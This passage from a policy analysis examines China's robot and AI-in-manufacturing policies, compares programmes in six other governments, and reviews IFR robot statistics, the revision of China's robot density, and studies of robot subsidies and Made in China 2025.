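These rules give officials a motive to inflate their figures, but they don't show that officials do so. Shanghai sends experts to inspect nominated factories, makes applicants defend their case and publishes the list before confirming it. Jiangsu uses its automatic grade only as a reference for the later selection. The rules are more likely to distort which factories officials choose to help. A bureau with two staff members and a deadline has more to gain from helping a well-run electronics plant get its certificate than from spending the year on a foundry that has never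 kept digital records.

Target-setting is open to the same influence. Shanghai Municipal Government's *上海市推动制造业高质量发展三年行动计划(2023－2025年)* (2023) set a target robot density of 360 by 2025. By January 2026 the city was reporting more than 500, up from 260 in 2023, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to further boost advanced manufacturing* (2026). Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai unveils plan to boost advanced manufacturing by 2028* (2026) sets a target of 600 for 2028. Officials had just reported that density nearly doubled in about two years, yet they promised a rise of less than 20 percent over the next three. They may expect the easy installations to run out, but a modest target is also safer for whoever has to meet it.

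Beijing knows about these habits. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked local officials whether every province had to build up AI, computing power and electric vehicles, according to American Affairs. The AI + Manufacturing initiative also calls for measures against "rat race" competition, in which too many similar firms chase the same market, but it has given every province the same list of things to count.

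### Six other governments

Other governments use some of the same tools, but none of the six below combines them with a nationwide chain of local targets. Their budgets are hard to compare because some cover robots, others cover chips or computing power, and several include private money that the state hopes to attract. The sums here are what governments announced at the start of each programme.

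South Korea comes closest to China in its focus on factories. Its Fourth Basic Plan on Intelligent Robots, from January 2024, aims for one million robots in industry and services by 2030, with more than 3 trillion won of public and private investment. In September 2025 the industry ministry added the M.AX Alliance, which brings together about 1,000 companies and institutes to build AI for manufacturing and share data. A shipbuilder, for example, can receive public research money for a joint project with an AI start-up and a university. The alliance has working groups on defence products, humanoids, ships and home appliances.

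Japan's programme responds to a shortage of workers. A small food company can choose a palletising robot from a government catalogue of labour-saving equipment, and the state pays about half the price, up to a cap. This subsidy reaches firms that would never apply for a research grant. Most of the money, however, goes to AI and semiconductors. In November 2024 the government promised them more than 10 trillion yen of support by fiscal year 2030, which it hoped would lead to 50 trillion yen of public and private investment over ten years. The government treats defence production as a separate strategic field.

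The United States relies mainly on tax relief. Since July 2025 a firm can again deduct the whole cost of new machinery from its taxable profit in the first year. On a $1 million robot cell, that cuts the first year's tax by $210,000, but the firm would otherwise have received the same deduction over about seven years. At an interest rate of 8 percent, getting it early is worth roughly $36,000, less than 4 percent of the price. A Chinese city that covers 30 percent of the cost of the same cell gives the buyer $300,000.

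The US government spends little directly on factory AI, and that spending is closely tied to defence. The Defense Department set up the Advanced Robotics for Manufacturing Institute in Pittsburgh in 2017, and the AI Action Plan of 2025 lists the Defense Production Act among the ways to finance new manufacturing technology. That law lets the government pay companies to build capacity that it considers essential to national defence. In December 2025 the federal standards agency NIST announced $20 million for two AI centres, one of them for manufacturing. American Affairs notes that the United States has no deployment mandate comparable to AI+ and no national compute vouchers for start-ups. US factory owners therefore automate when they expect a profit, which avoids paying for idle robots but leaves small suppliers to fund automation themselves.

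The European Union's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 directs about €1 billion from existing programmes to the use of AI in a range of sectors, including manufacturing and defence. The "AI factories" in EU documents are supercomputing centres where companies and researchers can train models. Small manufacturers may get more use from the European Digital Innovation Hubs, a network of more than 200 centres where a firm can test a vision system before buying one. The EU wants 75 percent of companies to use AI, cloud computing or data analytics by 2030, so a company that rents online storage would count towards the target.

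India subsidises production more than automation. Its Production Linked Incentive schemes, which began in 2020 and total about 1.97 trillion rupees, give firms in 14 sectors a percentage of their additional sales. A phone maker earns the same payment whether it expands with robots or with new workers, and where wages are low it will often choose workers. The IndiaAI Mission of 2024, with about 104 billion rupees over five years, subsidises computing power and has no particular focus on factories. The incentive schemes cover drones, but the defence ministry runs its own programme for military start-ups.

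In 2024 Vladimir Putin ordered the Russian government to bring the country into the world's top 25 for robot density by 2030. A national project called Means of Production and Automation began in 2025 to support robot and machine-tool makers, and a state fund lends to manufacturers at low interest. The project's stated purpose is technological leadership, not weapons. Because the target is a ranking, Russia could install many robots and still miss it if other countries install more.

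| Government | Main programmes | Money and instruments | Main target | Is defence a stated aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI+ (2025); AI + Manufacturing (2026) | Existing funds, including a 60bn-yuan AI fund; local vouchers; pilot bases; graded factories; state firms as first users | By 2027: 1,000 agents, 100 datasets, 500 uses, 1,000 benchmark firms | Not in the factory initiative |
| South Korea | Fourth robot plan (2024); M.AX Alliance (2025) | Over 3tn won, public and private, by 2030; joint research projects | One million robots by 2030 | Yes, in one working group |
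| Japan | AI and chip support (2024); equipment subsidy for small firms | Over 10tn yen, mostly for AI and chips; about half the price of listed equipment | 50tn yen of investment over ten years | In a separate programme |
| United States | 2025 tax law; AI Action Plan (2025); robotics institute (2017) | Full first-year deduction for machinery; $20m for AI centres; defence funding | No national target for AI in factories | Yes |
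| European Union | Apply AI Strategy (2025) | About €1bn from existing programmes; test centres for small firms | 75% of firms using AI, cloud or data analytics by 2030 | Yes, as one sector |
| India | Production incentives (2020); IndiaAI Mission (2024) | 1.97tn rupees for extra sales; 104bn rupees, partly for cheaper computing | Higher output in 14 sectors | Mostly in separate programmes |
| Russia | Means of Production and Automation (2025) | Support for robot makers; low-interest loans | Top 25 in robot density by 2030 | No, the stated aim is technological leadership |

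## How much automation has resulted, and what do the counts measure?

China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 percent of the world total. The United States installed about 38,500, Japan 36,200 and South Korea 30,000, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026. The number of robots at work worldwide reached 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier.

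China's total beat its previous record by almost 60,000. Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, reports that the world total rose 11 percent to 603,000, also an increase of about 60,000. The rest of the world therefore installed about as many robots as in 2024. Gains in countries such as the United States and India offset declines in Japan and the European Union.

Three industries installed 72 percent of China's new robots. Electrical and electronics plants installed 96,400, carmakers and their suppliers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Preliminary IFR figures for the United States show 13,500 new robots in the car industry, more than a third of the US total, but only about 3,000 in metal and machinery. Chinese metal and machinery firms thus installed about 26 times as many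 robots as American ones.

In 2025, Chinese suppliers sold 195,000 robots at home, 15 percent more than in 2024, but their share of the market fell from 57 percent to 55 percent because foreign suppliers' sales grew by 27 percent. Robots from either source add to automation, but 2025 was a slightly worse year than 2024 for the goal of depending less on foreign technology.

### What IFR counts as a robot

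IFR follows the ISO definition, with some rules of its own. Its statistics leave out machines built for one task and controlled by a larger machine, such as equipment that places components on circuit boards or loads a particular machine tool (Müller, 2025, *World Robotics 2025*). An electronics plant full of such equipment could be highly automated but have hardly any robots in the statistics. A robot arm that mixes drinks in a bar does count, because it has the same mechanical structure as a factory arm. An arm on a wheeled cart counts as one industrial robot, while a cart without an arm counts as a service robot.

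Each robot adds one to a country's total, whether it is a small arm that packs phone chargers or a large one that lifts car bodies, so the total is a poor guide to how much work the country's robots can do.

Robot makers supply the numbers, either directly or through national associations. Müller says the data cover almost the whole market, although the Chinese association can report only its own members' sales. IFR asks for installations but also accepts shipments, so the statistics may include robots still in warehouses. Suppliers rarely know how many hours a week their robots run, so the count includes idle ones.

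Figures for a single industry can also change sharply without a similar change across its factories. Popa reports that robot installations in China's textile industry fell 92 percent in 2025, and that those in food and beverages fell 37 percent after rising 86 percent the year before. A few large orders could cause swings like these, as could IFR's confidentiality rule, which moves a figure into an "unspecified" category when fewer than four companies contribute to it.

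Other organisations publish different totals. *China's Industrial Robot Installations Rose 5% Last Year Amid Global Decline* (Liu, 2025) gives Chinese output of 556,000 robots in 2024, sales of 302,000 and about 290,000 installations by IFR's early count, which IFR later revised to 295,000. The sales and installation figures are close, but output is almost twice as high. Exports must account for some of the difference, and the output figure may include machines that IFR leaves out. Using output to measure automation in Chinese factories would therefore overstate it considerably.

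### How IFR estimates the stock

The number of working robots in a country is an estimate, not a direct count. For every country except Japan, whose own association does the calculation, IFR adds up the installations of the last 12 years and assumes that every robot leaves service after that. In a country that installs 1,000 robots a year, the estimated stock is 12,000. The true stock would be 15,000 if robots there last 15 years, and 5,000 if they last five.

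IFR's estimate of the robot stock assumes that each robot lasts 12 years, which could make the estimate too low or too high. A study from 2000 suggested that robots might last closer to 15 years, but Müller expects today's low-cost robots to last less than five. IFR plans to keep the 12-year rule because it sees no practical way to observe how many robots are actually in use.

China's estimated stock is less sensitive to the assumed service life than that of a country with steady purchases, because China bought so many of its robots recently. IFR (2025) put the stock at 2.027 million in 2024. Adding the 354,000 robots installed in 2025 and subtracting those that reached the end of their assumed life gives roughly 2.35 million, a little under half the world total. Before 2025, China had never installed more than 295,000 in a year. If every robot lasted only five years, the stock would be at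 most 354,000 + 4 × 295,000, or about 1.53 million. That is about a third lower than the estimate, but still nearly four times the American stock of 394,000 in 2024.

The 12-year rule will also slow growth in China's estimated robot stock later. The 295,000 robots China installed in 2024 will leave the estimate in 2036, and China will have to install as many that year to keep the estimate from falling.

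### Why China's robot density fell by two thirds

China's robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, appeared to rise sharply for years. Robotics 24/7's *Robot Density Nearly Doubled Globally in the Past 5 Years* reported 246 for 2020, ninth in the world. IFR's *China overtakes USA in robot density* (2022) gave 322 for 2021, and IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) gave 470 for 2023, which put China third, ahead of Germany and Japan. But in April 2026, IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gave 166 for 2024, 22nd in the world.

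China had not lost any robots. IFR had switched to new employment data from China's National Bureau of Statistics, and dividing the stock by the density shows how large the change was:

manufacturing workers = robots ÷ density × 10,000

For 2021, about 1.2 million robots at a density of 322 per 10,000 workers imply about 37 million workers. IFR's president at the time, Takayuki Ito, gave the same workforce figure in IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density*. For 2024, 2.027 million robots at a density of 166 imply about 122 million workers. Chinese manufacturing did not add 85 million workers in three years, so the earlier figure must have left out most of the workforce.

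*China's Robot Density is Overstated*, a blog post by ameliakmichael, attributes the gap to the old figure's source, a statistical yearbook whose conventions date from the planned economy and miss many private companies. China's 2023 economic census found 105 million manufacturing employees and another 18 million self-employed people. Counting only the employees, ameliakmichael calculates a density of 167 for 2023.

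That looks like a match for IFR's 166, but the two figures are for different years. IFR reported that 166 was 17 percent higher than the year before, which implies about 142 for 2023. Dividing Ameliakmichael's roughly 1.75 million robots by all 123 million workers also gives 142 per 10,000, so IFR seems to include the self-employed. Without them, China's density for 2025 would be about 224 instead of the 193 that IFR now reports. If IFR leaves the self-employed out for other countries, 193 is somewhat too low for a fair comparison, but even at 224 China would be well behind the United States at 323.

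Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania* reports that China's robot density rose 147 percent between 2020 and 2025, so the 2020 figure can be estimated on the new basis. The 2021 estimate below is 1.2 million robots divided by 122 million workers.

| Year | Density IFR first published for China | World rank at the time | Density with the newer workforce data |
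|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 246 | 9th | about 78 |
| 2021 | 322 | 5th | about 98 |
| 2023 | 470 | 3rd | about 142 |
| 2024 | 166 | 22nd | 166 |
| 2025 | 193 | 19th | 193 |

### What the revision changes

On the new figures, China never overtook the United States, Germany or Japan in density. Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) lists South Korea first for 2025 with 1,066, followed by Singapore with 873, Germany with 469 and Japan with 452. The revision also lowered the reported world average, from 162 for 2023 to 132 for 2024. Anyone comparing the two annual reports without knowing about the revision would conclude that the world's factories had become less automated in a year of heavy robot purchases.

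Other countries' figures also move for reasons unrelated to robots. South Korea's density rose from 1,012 in 2023 to 1,220 in 2024, then fell to 1,066 in 2025, although its factories installed about 30,000 robots each year. Employment data arrive late, so IFR often uses preliminary numbers and corrects them afterwards. A difference of a few places in the ranking, or of 5 percent between two countries, therefore means little.

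Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International welcomed the better data and said people would have to rethink how they see China as a robot power, according to *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026). Jeff Burnstein, president of the American trade group A3, expected China to advance quickly at its present pace. China's robot density rose by 27 points in 2025 and that of the United States by 16. China would catch up in about 12 years if both countries kept adding as many points each year as they did in 2025, or in about five if both kept growing at the same percentage rates.

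The new workforce figure also makes China's purchases look less exceptional. The American robot stock and density for 2024 imply about 12.8 million manufacturing workers. On that basis, the United States installed about 30 robots per 10,000 workers in 2025, and China about 29. China's density still rose faster, because a larger share of the American robots replaced old ones.

The total number of robots probably matters more to rivalry between states than the number per worker, since a country's output depends on all its factories together. The revision did not change that total, but it suggests that Chinese industry has much further to go before it runs short of manual jobs to automate.

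China's 2021 robotics plan aimed to double robot density by 2025. IFR had published a density of 246 for 2020, so the goal meant about 490, usually rounded to 500. With the old workforce figure of 37 million, China passed that level in 2024, with a density of about 548. With the new figure, density still more than doubled, from about 78 to 193, so China met the goal as a ratio. But reaching 500 with the new figure would require 6.1 million robots, more than the whole world has today.

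To double robot density again between 2025 and 2030, China needs about 4.7 million robots in operation. IFR expects Chinese installations to grow by 5 to 10 percent a year through 2029. Even if they grew by 10 percent a year through 2030, factories would add about 2.4 million robots, just enough to reach that total if no old ones were retired. The target therefore probably requires faster growth or a smaller workforce. Density also rises when a factory closes a manual workshop and dismisses the staff, even if it buys no robots.

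Local figures have the same weakness. Shanghai's claim of more than 500 robots per 10,000 workers dates from January 2026, before IFR published its revision. If the city used the narrower count of workers, its density under the revised method could be far lower.

### Robots, smart factories and AI

A country can have many robots and use little AI. South Korea leads the world in robot density, but its factories use only 34 percent of their data to make decisions and raise productivity, which is below the world average (이 2026, *로봇 밀도 세계 1위 한국…공장 데이터 활용은 평균 밑돌아*). A welding robot that repeats a fixed program does not need such data. The IFR figures therefore do not measure how far AI has spread. The main Chinese source for that is the industry ministry, MIIT.

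By mid-2026, China had more than 56,000 basic-level smart factories, over 9,000 at the advanced level, more than 500 at the excellence level and 15 at the leading level, according to ministry figures that Xinhua reported in October. These totals are cumulative, so they may still include factories that earned a grade and later abandoned the system. Only the top two grades require AI, so about 515 factories had to use it to qualify, fewer than one for every hundred at the basic level. The rest may well use some AI, but their grades are evidence of digital equipment, such as networked machines and electronic work orders.

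The ministry also says that more than 30 percent of manufacturing firms above the official size threshold have adopted AI. That is about 150,000 of half a million firms, nearly three times the number of basic-level smart factories. Some of these firms may never have applied for a smart-factory grade, and others may use AI only for office work, such as translating emails or writing product descriptions.

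Estimates of AI use from Western surveys vary widely. In the US Census Bureau survey that McElheran and colleagues analysed, 23 percent of manufacturing plants used some AI in 2021. In another Census Bureau survey, which covered firms in all industries, only 9 to 10 percent reported in mid-2025 that they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that about 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025.

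These numbers are not enough to rank China first, because the surveys cover different firms. The Chinese survey covers only firms with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, about $3 million, which excludes most small workshops. Suppose a city has 1,000 manufacturers, 200 of them above that threshold. If 60 of the larger firms and 40 of the smaller ones use AI, the ministry's method gives 30 percent, while a survey of all firms gives 10 percent. In the Eurostat data, about 17 percent of firms with 10 to 49 employees used AI, compared with 55 percent of those with 250 or more. China's 30 percent is above the EU average but well below the figure for large European firms.

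The questions also differ. A firm whose only use of AI was a trial that ended last year could say it "has adopted AI" but not that it "used AI in the last two weeks." Eurostat's figure covers shops, hotels and software companies as well as factories. Respondents' incentives also differ. A plant manager gains nothing by exaggerating on a confidential census form, whereas a Chinese firm may be reporting to the same local officials who hand out subsidies and need adoption figures for their own targets.

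Researchers could usefully compare countries by asking plants of the same size in each one whether AI currently controls, schedules or inspects any step of production, and how much of their output passes through that step.

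## Did China's robot subsidies and Made in China 2025 raise output and productivity?

China's robot subsidies probably raised output a little, mainly at large firms. The available evidence does not show that the subsidies or Made in China 2025 (MIC2025) made Chinese industry more productive. Few researchers have tried to estimate what would have happened without the programmes. Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, describe the systematic study of China's industrial policy as still in its infancy.

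### Cities that subsidised robots

For the most detailed study of the subsidies, *How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?* (2024), Runhong Ma searched a database of Chinese laws and regulations for city documents that promised a definite payment to firms buying or renting robots, and found 244 from 2014 to 2023. The number of cities with such a subsidy rose from two in 2014 to 93 in 2023, about a third of all cities. The average subsidy covered 17.5 percent of the cost, or $7,000 on a $40,000 robot. About 85 percent of the policies set no conditions on a firm's size or qualifications, but 43 percent paid only for locally made robots, and another 28 percent paid more for them.

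Cities with more tax revenue and more large factories were more likely to offer a subsidy, so simply comparing cities with and without one would be misleading. Ma instead grouped the 63 cities that had started by 2020 according to their starting year, and built a comparison for each group from the 219 cities that had not started. Each comparison is a weighted average, with weights chosen so that its trend before the subsidy resembles the group's. Ma attributes any gap that opens afterwards to the subsidy. For example, if robot patents rose by 40 percent in the subsidising cities and by 25 percent in their comparison, Ma would attribute the 15-point difference to the subsidy.

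By this method, the subsidies raised applications for robotics patents by about 13.6 percent and the number of new robot makers by 29.5 percent. Patents overall did not rise significantly, which suggests that Ma's results do not simply reflect a general boom in those cities. But the number of new manufacturing firms fell by 14 percent, and by 37 percent in electronics, where robots are common. Among manufacturers with annual sales above 20 million yuan, revenue rose by 7.8 percent, assets by 6.4 percent and employment by 5.8 percent, although the number of these firms did not increase.

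None of these figures counts robots in use, because no city-level data on robot use exist. Ma reasons that because most of the subsidies favoured local robots, growth in the local robot industry is a sign that local factories were buying more. This inference is loose, because a city that subsidises robot buyers may also subsidise robot makers, and a new robot company can survive on grants for a while without selling much. Perlongo (2016), in *This is the dark side of China's growing robotics sector*, relayed a newspaper report that companies had fraudulently obtained huge robotics subsidies from local governments. A company set up to claim a grant would still count as a new robot maker.

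The estimated fall in new firms also grows from 8 percent in the first year to about 70 percent five years later, which is implausibly large for a discount on one kind of machine. Ma's data on new firms end in 2019, so the five-year figure can only come from the two cities that started in 2014. Rising land prices and wages may have pushed new factories out of such cities during the same years.

Dan Su, an economist at the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, raised a related objection to a 2025 version that Ma wrote with Yuxiao Hu. In *Discussion of "How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?"*, Su (2025) pointed out that the gap between cities that started early and cities that started late was already widening before 2014, so some of the later difference might have appeared without any subsidy. Ma weights the cities to address this, which leaves no significant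 gaps in the years before the subsidies began. The matched cities might still have diverged afterward without the subsidies.

### Why a subsidy can raise output and lower productivity

Ma explains the pattern with a model in which some firms borrow more cheaply than others. In the model, a firm ranks its production tasks from the easiest to automate to the hardest. It gives robots every task up to the point, *J*, where a person and a robot cost the same:

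*w* ÷ γ(*J*) = (1 − τ) × *r* + Φ

The left side is the cost of doing task *J* by hand, where *w* is the wage and γ(*J*) is how productive a person is at that task compared with a robot. The right side is the cost of using a robot, which is the ordinary cost of capital, *r*, reduced by the subsidy rate τ, plus Φ, the extra cost a firm faces because it has trouble borrowing. The subsidy reduces *r* but not Φ.

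Suppose a robot costs a large firm that borrows easily 100,000 yuan a year (Φ = 0) and a small firm that doesn't 150,000 (Φ = 50,000). That gap is realistic, since Ma estimates that a manufacturer with average assets paid about 50 percent extra for capital in 2010. A 20 percent subsidy takes 20,000 yuan off both figures, which cuts the large firm's cost by 20 percent and the small firm's by 13 percent. The large firm therefore automates more, lowers its prices further and takes customers from the small one. This would explain why big manufacturers grew while fewer people started new ones.

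Ma fitted a fuller version of the model to Chinese industry and ran it with different subsidy rates to estimate the effect on the whole economy. The changes below are relative to no subsidy, and the welfare measure weights everyone's well-being equally.

| Subsidy rate | Robot demand | Output | TFP | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +13% | +0.3% | −0.5% | +0.2% |
| 10% | +28% | +0.6% | −1.1% | +0.2% |
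| 20% | +65% | +1.2% | −2.4% | −0.6% |
| 30% | +113% | +1.7% | −4.1% | −3.2% |

Output rises while TFP falls because the country uses more machinery but distributes it less well. Ma measures TFP by comparing actual output with the most that the same labour and capital could have produced. With a 20 percent subsidy, an economy that used to make 100 units makes about 101.2. It would have made about 103.7 if it had spread its larger stock of machines among firms as well as it spread the old one. The shortfall of about 2.5 units arises because many of the additional robots go to firms that already had plenty, while other firms still do by hand what a robot could do more cheaply.

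A 20 percent subsidy also raises revenue by 5.3 percent for the top tenth of firms and lowers it by 1.7 percent for the bottom half. According to Ma's text, a subsidy starts to harm welfare above 20 percent, but the table shows a small loss at 20 percent. The average Chinese subsidy of 17.5 percent is therefore close to the point where the harm exceeds the benefit.

These are predictions, and nobody has observed a 2.4 percent fall in Chinese TFP. Su notes that Ma took many of the model's parameters from other studies, and that the borrowing costs for robots come from data on other equipment. More seriously, the paper does not discuss whether the firms that struggle to borrow are also more productive. If they are, the subsidy steers robots away from the best factories and the loss could exceed 2.4 percent. If cheap credit mostly goes to well-run firms, the loss could be much smaller.

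The model also leaves out the growth of robot makers that Ma found in the cities. It takes the price of robots as given, so it doesn't account for companies that sell more robots, learn from them and bring out cheaper models. This may make the subsidies look worse than they turn out to be. But demand subsidies don't always help producers in this way. Ma's later doctoral thesis, *Thesis in macroeconomics and Chinese economy* (2025), reports that purchase subsidies for electric vehicles did little to increase patenting along the supply chain, whereas public procurement increased it a lot. The thesis keeps the estimates of 1.2 percent more output and 2.4 percent less TFP.

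If Ma's explanation is right, a government that wants small factories to automate should help them borrow. Su suggested testing subsidies for small or credit-starved firms, which the model does not yet cover. Some cities already combine several kinds of support. Beijing's 2026 industry fund offers interest subsidies on bank loans, compute vouchers and equity, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Policy Support for Robotics Firms Shows Defense Integration*. Interest subsidies make loans cheaper, but they don't help workshops that banks refuse to lend to.

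### Listed firms under Made in China 2025

MIC2025 was much broader than the robot subsidies, and the government never published a list of the firms it supported. Companies on Chinese stock exchanges have to disclose their subsidies, but only 109 of about 286,000 subsidy records list the plan as the reason. Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, therefore searched the firms' annual reports from 2015 to 2018 for the plan's name and treated the manufacturers that mentioned it as beneficiaries. Their main comparison covers 1,657 manufacturers, including 718 classified as beneficiaries in this way. They compared how each beneficiary changed after first mentioning the plan with how the others changed in the same years.

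The beneficiaries received about 20 percent more in innovation subsidies, but no more in subsidies overall. They also spent more on research and development, by about 0.45 percent of sales, compared with the average firm's total of 3.9 percent. Branstetter and Li found no clear gain in patents, sales per employee, TFP or profit margins. Their best estimate for TFP is a gain of 1.1 percent, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. That range excludes a large improvement but includes both no gain and a gain of 3 percent.

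The two groups received similar amounts of money overall, so the study mostly shows that firms connected with MIC2025 did no better than firms that got about as much support from other programmes. It provides little evidence on whether subsidies work at all. Testing that would require a comparison with similar firms that received nothing, and those are hard to find among China's listed manufacturers.

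The statistics could also miss some real gains. In the 2022 draft, the TFP comparison adjusts for each firm's sales, which would remove part of any improvement that showed up as higher sales. The patent figures could instead overstate the gains, because officials considered patents when choosing which firms to support, and the beneficiaries' Chinese patents were already growing faster before they joined. The sample also excludes unlisted firms, which are nearly all of China's industrial firms.

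The objection that the plan had too little time to raise productivity is weaker than it seems. Branstetter and Li's main results stop in 2018, when companies largely stopped mentioning the plan during the trade war with the United States, but they extended the comparison to 2021 and still found no productivity gain. Six years should be enough for at least the earliest beneficiaries to recover from a productivity dip like the one McElheran and colleagues found among American plants that adopted AI, although the pandemic makes 2020 and 2021 poor years to look for a recovery.

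The journal *Research Policy* published a revised version of the 2022 draft in 2024. The draft's abstract reports little sign of an increase in research spending, although the draft's results show research spending rising relative to sales. The published version reports this rise, according to *Has "Made in China 2025" Caused China's Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre that studies the Chinese economy. The revision also counts European patents and separately examines firms that disclosed government money tied to the plan. These firms might have been expected to show the strongest effect, but the conclusion about productivity did not change.

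Studies using other methods find similar results. *The Power and Pitfalls of Industrial Policy* examines an earlier programme, the Strategic Emerging Industries initiative, by comparing industries in different cities from 2010 to 2018. Targeted industries had higher output, higher revenue and more patents, but patent quality improved little. In *When Industrial Policy Meets Comparative Advantage*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that small innovative firms had tended to innovate more in industries suited to local conditions, and that MIC2025 weakened this link. For instance, a city with cheap land and few engineers might do well in furniture, but a national list of ten high-tech sectors gives its officials a reason to back chip packaging.

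### How many of its targets did China meet?

An official advisory body also set out more than 250 targets for MIC2025 in a technical roadmap. In *Made in China 2025*, a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025) compare the main targets with the results and conclude that China broadly met its goals in half of the sectors: electric vehicles, electrical equipment, medicines and medical devices, ships, and space equipment. This count is slightly generous, because the plan treats space and aviation as one sector, and China missed all seven aviation targets they list.

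China did poorly on machine tools, the computer-controlled machines that cut and shape metal parts. Chinese firms were supposed to supply 80 percent of the home market by 2025 but have about a third. Fanuc, Mitsubishi and Siemens hold most of the rest. They are best known in this industry for the electronic controllers that steer the machines, so the one-third figure may describe controllers better than whole machines. Chinese firms' share of the high-end market rose only from 8 percent in 2018 to 16 percent in 2022. Local governments stopped subsidizing the industry when they turned their attention to robots, and some firms went bankrupt.

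The results for robots are better but still mostly short of the targets. The target was for Chinese makers to hold 70 percent of the home market by 2025. They held 18 percent in 2015, 52 percent in the first nine months of 2024 and, by IFR's count, 55 percent in 2025. China makes 80 to 90 percent of its own mid-range robot components but imports most of the advanced ones. It met the goal of having at least one company among the world's five largest robot makers because the Chinese appliance group Midea bought the German company Kuka in 2016. None of the larger home-grown makers has as much as 2 percent of the world market.

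*Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025), Rhodium Group's assessment for the US Chamber of Commerce, uses different criteria from the Commission's scorecard. It rates sectors on four measures: whether China still depends on imports, whether it still depends on foreign firms, whether Chinese firms lead in technology, and whether they compete well abroad. Its ratings often conflict with the Commission's. Blaugher and colleagues count electric vehicles as a success, but Rhodium rates them "mixed" on all four measures. Rhodium rates medicines and medical devices "weak" on two measures and "mixed" on the other two. In farm machinery, domestic equipment has about 90 percent of the home market against a target of 95 percent, which Blaugher and colleagues rate as a mixed result. The sector falls short on their scorecard because China missed its targets for revenue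 and high-end machines, yet Rhodium rates it "strong" on reducing dependence on foreign firms. The two assessments agree about machine tools and robots, which Rhodium rates "mixed" on three measures and "weak" on competing abroad.

According to BYU Political Review's *Made in China 2025*, former Chongqing mayor Huang Qifan claimed at a 2025 conference that China had met 96 percent of its MIC2025 targets. Chinese official media gave the figure little coverage. The figure cannot be checked without a list of the targets he counted.

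Counting the targets China met does not show what would have happened without the plan, which Ma's study and Branstetter and Li's both estimate. Blaugher and colleagues note that China was already on its way to dominating ships and electrical equipment before 2015, thanks to earlier state support. The planners also set some targets in line with growth they already expected, so meeting those is weak evidence that the plan worked. Targets in other sectors were far too optimistic. China aimed to make half of its own chips by 2020 and made about 17 percent, yet its share of the world's capacity for older types of logic chip rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023.

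### What the support costs

Estimates of China's annual spending on industrial policy range from 1.7 to 5 percent of GDP, according to Stanford SCCEI. The range is wide partly because much of the support is not cash. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *Industrial Policy in China*, Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) used company accounts and land records to estimate the combined value of cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land.

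Besides its budget cost, industrial policy lowers output when it steers capital to less productive uses. Suppose cheap loans lead a battery maker to buy a machine that adds 3 yuan of output a year for every 100 yuan invested, while a food company that cannot get a loan would have added 10. The country loses 7 yuan of output a year, which does not appear in any budget. Using a model of how firms use labour and capital, Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimate that such losses from China's industrial policies reduce the country's total factor productivity by about 1.2 percent. China's official defence budget is roughly the same share of GDP. Subsidies tended to make favoured firms produce too much, while trade and regulatory barriers held production down.

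The 1.2 percent loss covers all of China's industrial policies, and a rough comparison with Ma's model suggests it may be low. That model gives a loss twice as large for a 20 percent robot subsidy alone, but it assumes that every firm receives the subsidy and that it lasts until the economy has fully adjusted. In reality, a third of cities offered one. The two estimates also come from different models, so neither confirms the other. Both count only the misallocation of labour and capital. They leave out gains from learning, such as when a subsidised battery maker learns to build better batteries and its suppliers and rivals learn from it.

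In NewsDay's *The hidden costs of China's industrial policy*, the IMF economists accept that the policies helped build particular industries, but they blame part of the waste on local governments competing to subsidise the same national priorities. Stanford SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies* summarises research by Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu, which found that firms in cities that copied policies from elsewhere had lower revenue, profits and productivity. The AI + Manufacturing initiative could encourage more copying because it gives every province the same metrics.

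Boullenois and colleagues point out that China's TFP growth has stagnated over the past decade and describe profound waste from duplicated local projects. National stagnation is weak evidence against MIC2025 in particular, because the property slump and the pandemic happened in the same decade, but it makes it hard to argue that the plan greatly boosted the whole economy.

### Capacity and efficiency

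Capacity is how much a country's factories can make. Efficiency, or total factor productivity (TFP), is how much they make from the labour and capital they use. Suppose a country needs 200,000 lorry gearboxes a year, which two plants can supply. If three provinces each subsidise a plant of that size and the plants share the orders equally, the country uses 50% more capital to make the same number of gearboxes, so TFP is lower. Each plant runs at two thirds of capacity and loses money. In a war, however, the country could raise gearbox output by half without building new plants.

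Judged only by total factor productivity (TFP), the programme is a failure in peacetime. A defence ministry might still value the spare capacity, which could be used to raise production quickly in a war. Nobody planned it for that purpose, but the programme's losses are in effect the cost of keeping that capacity available.

Chinese machine tools resemble the gearbox example. Chinese makers dominate the cheaper end of their home market and export widely, including to Russia. They did this largely by cutting prices, and in 2024 their profits fell by 77 percent. Chinese carbon fibre capacity also rose, from about 20,000 tonnes in 2019 to 120,000 in 2023, nearly half the world total, mostly to supply makers of wind turbine blades. Aircraft and missiles use carbon fibre too, but usually higher grades. In shipbuilding, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur's *China's Industrial Policy* found that subsidies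 greatly raised China's world market share but left more yards idle.

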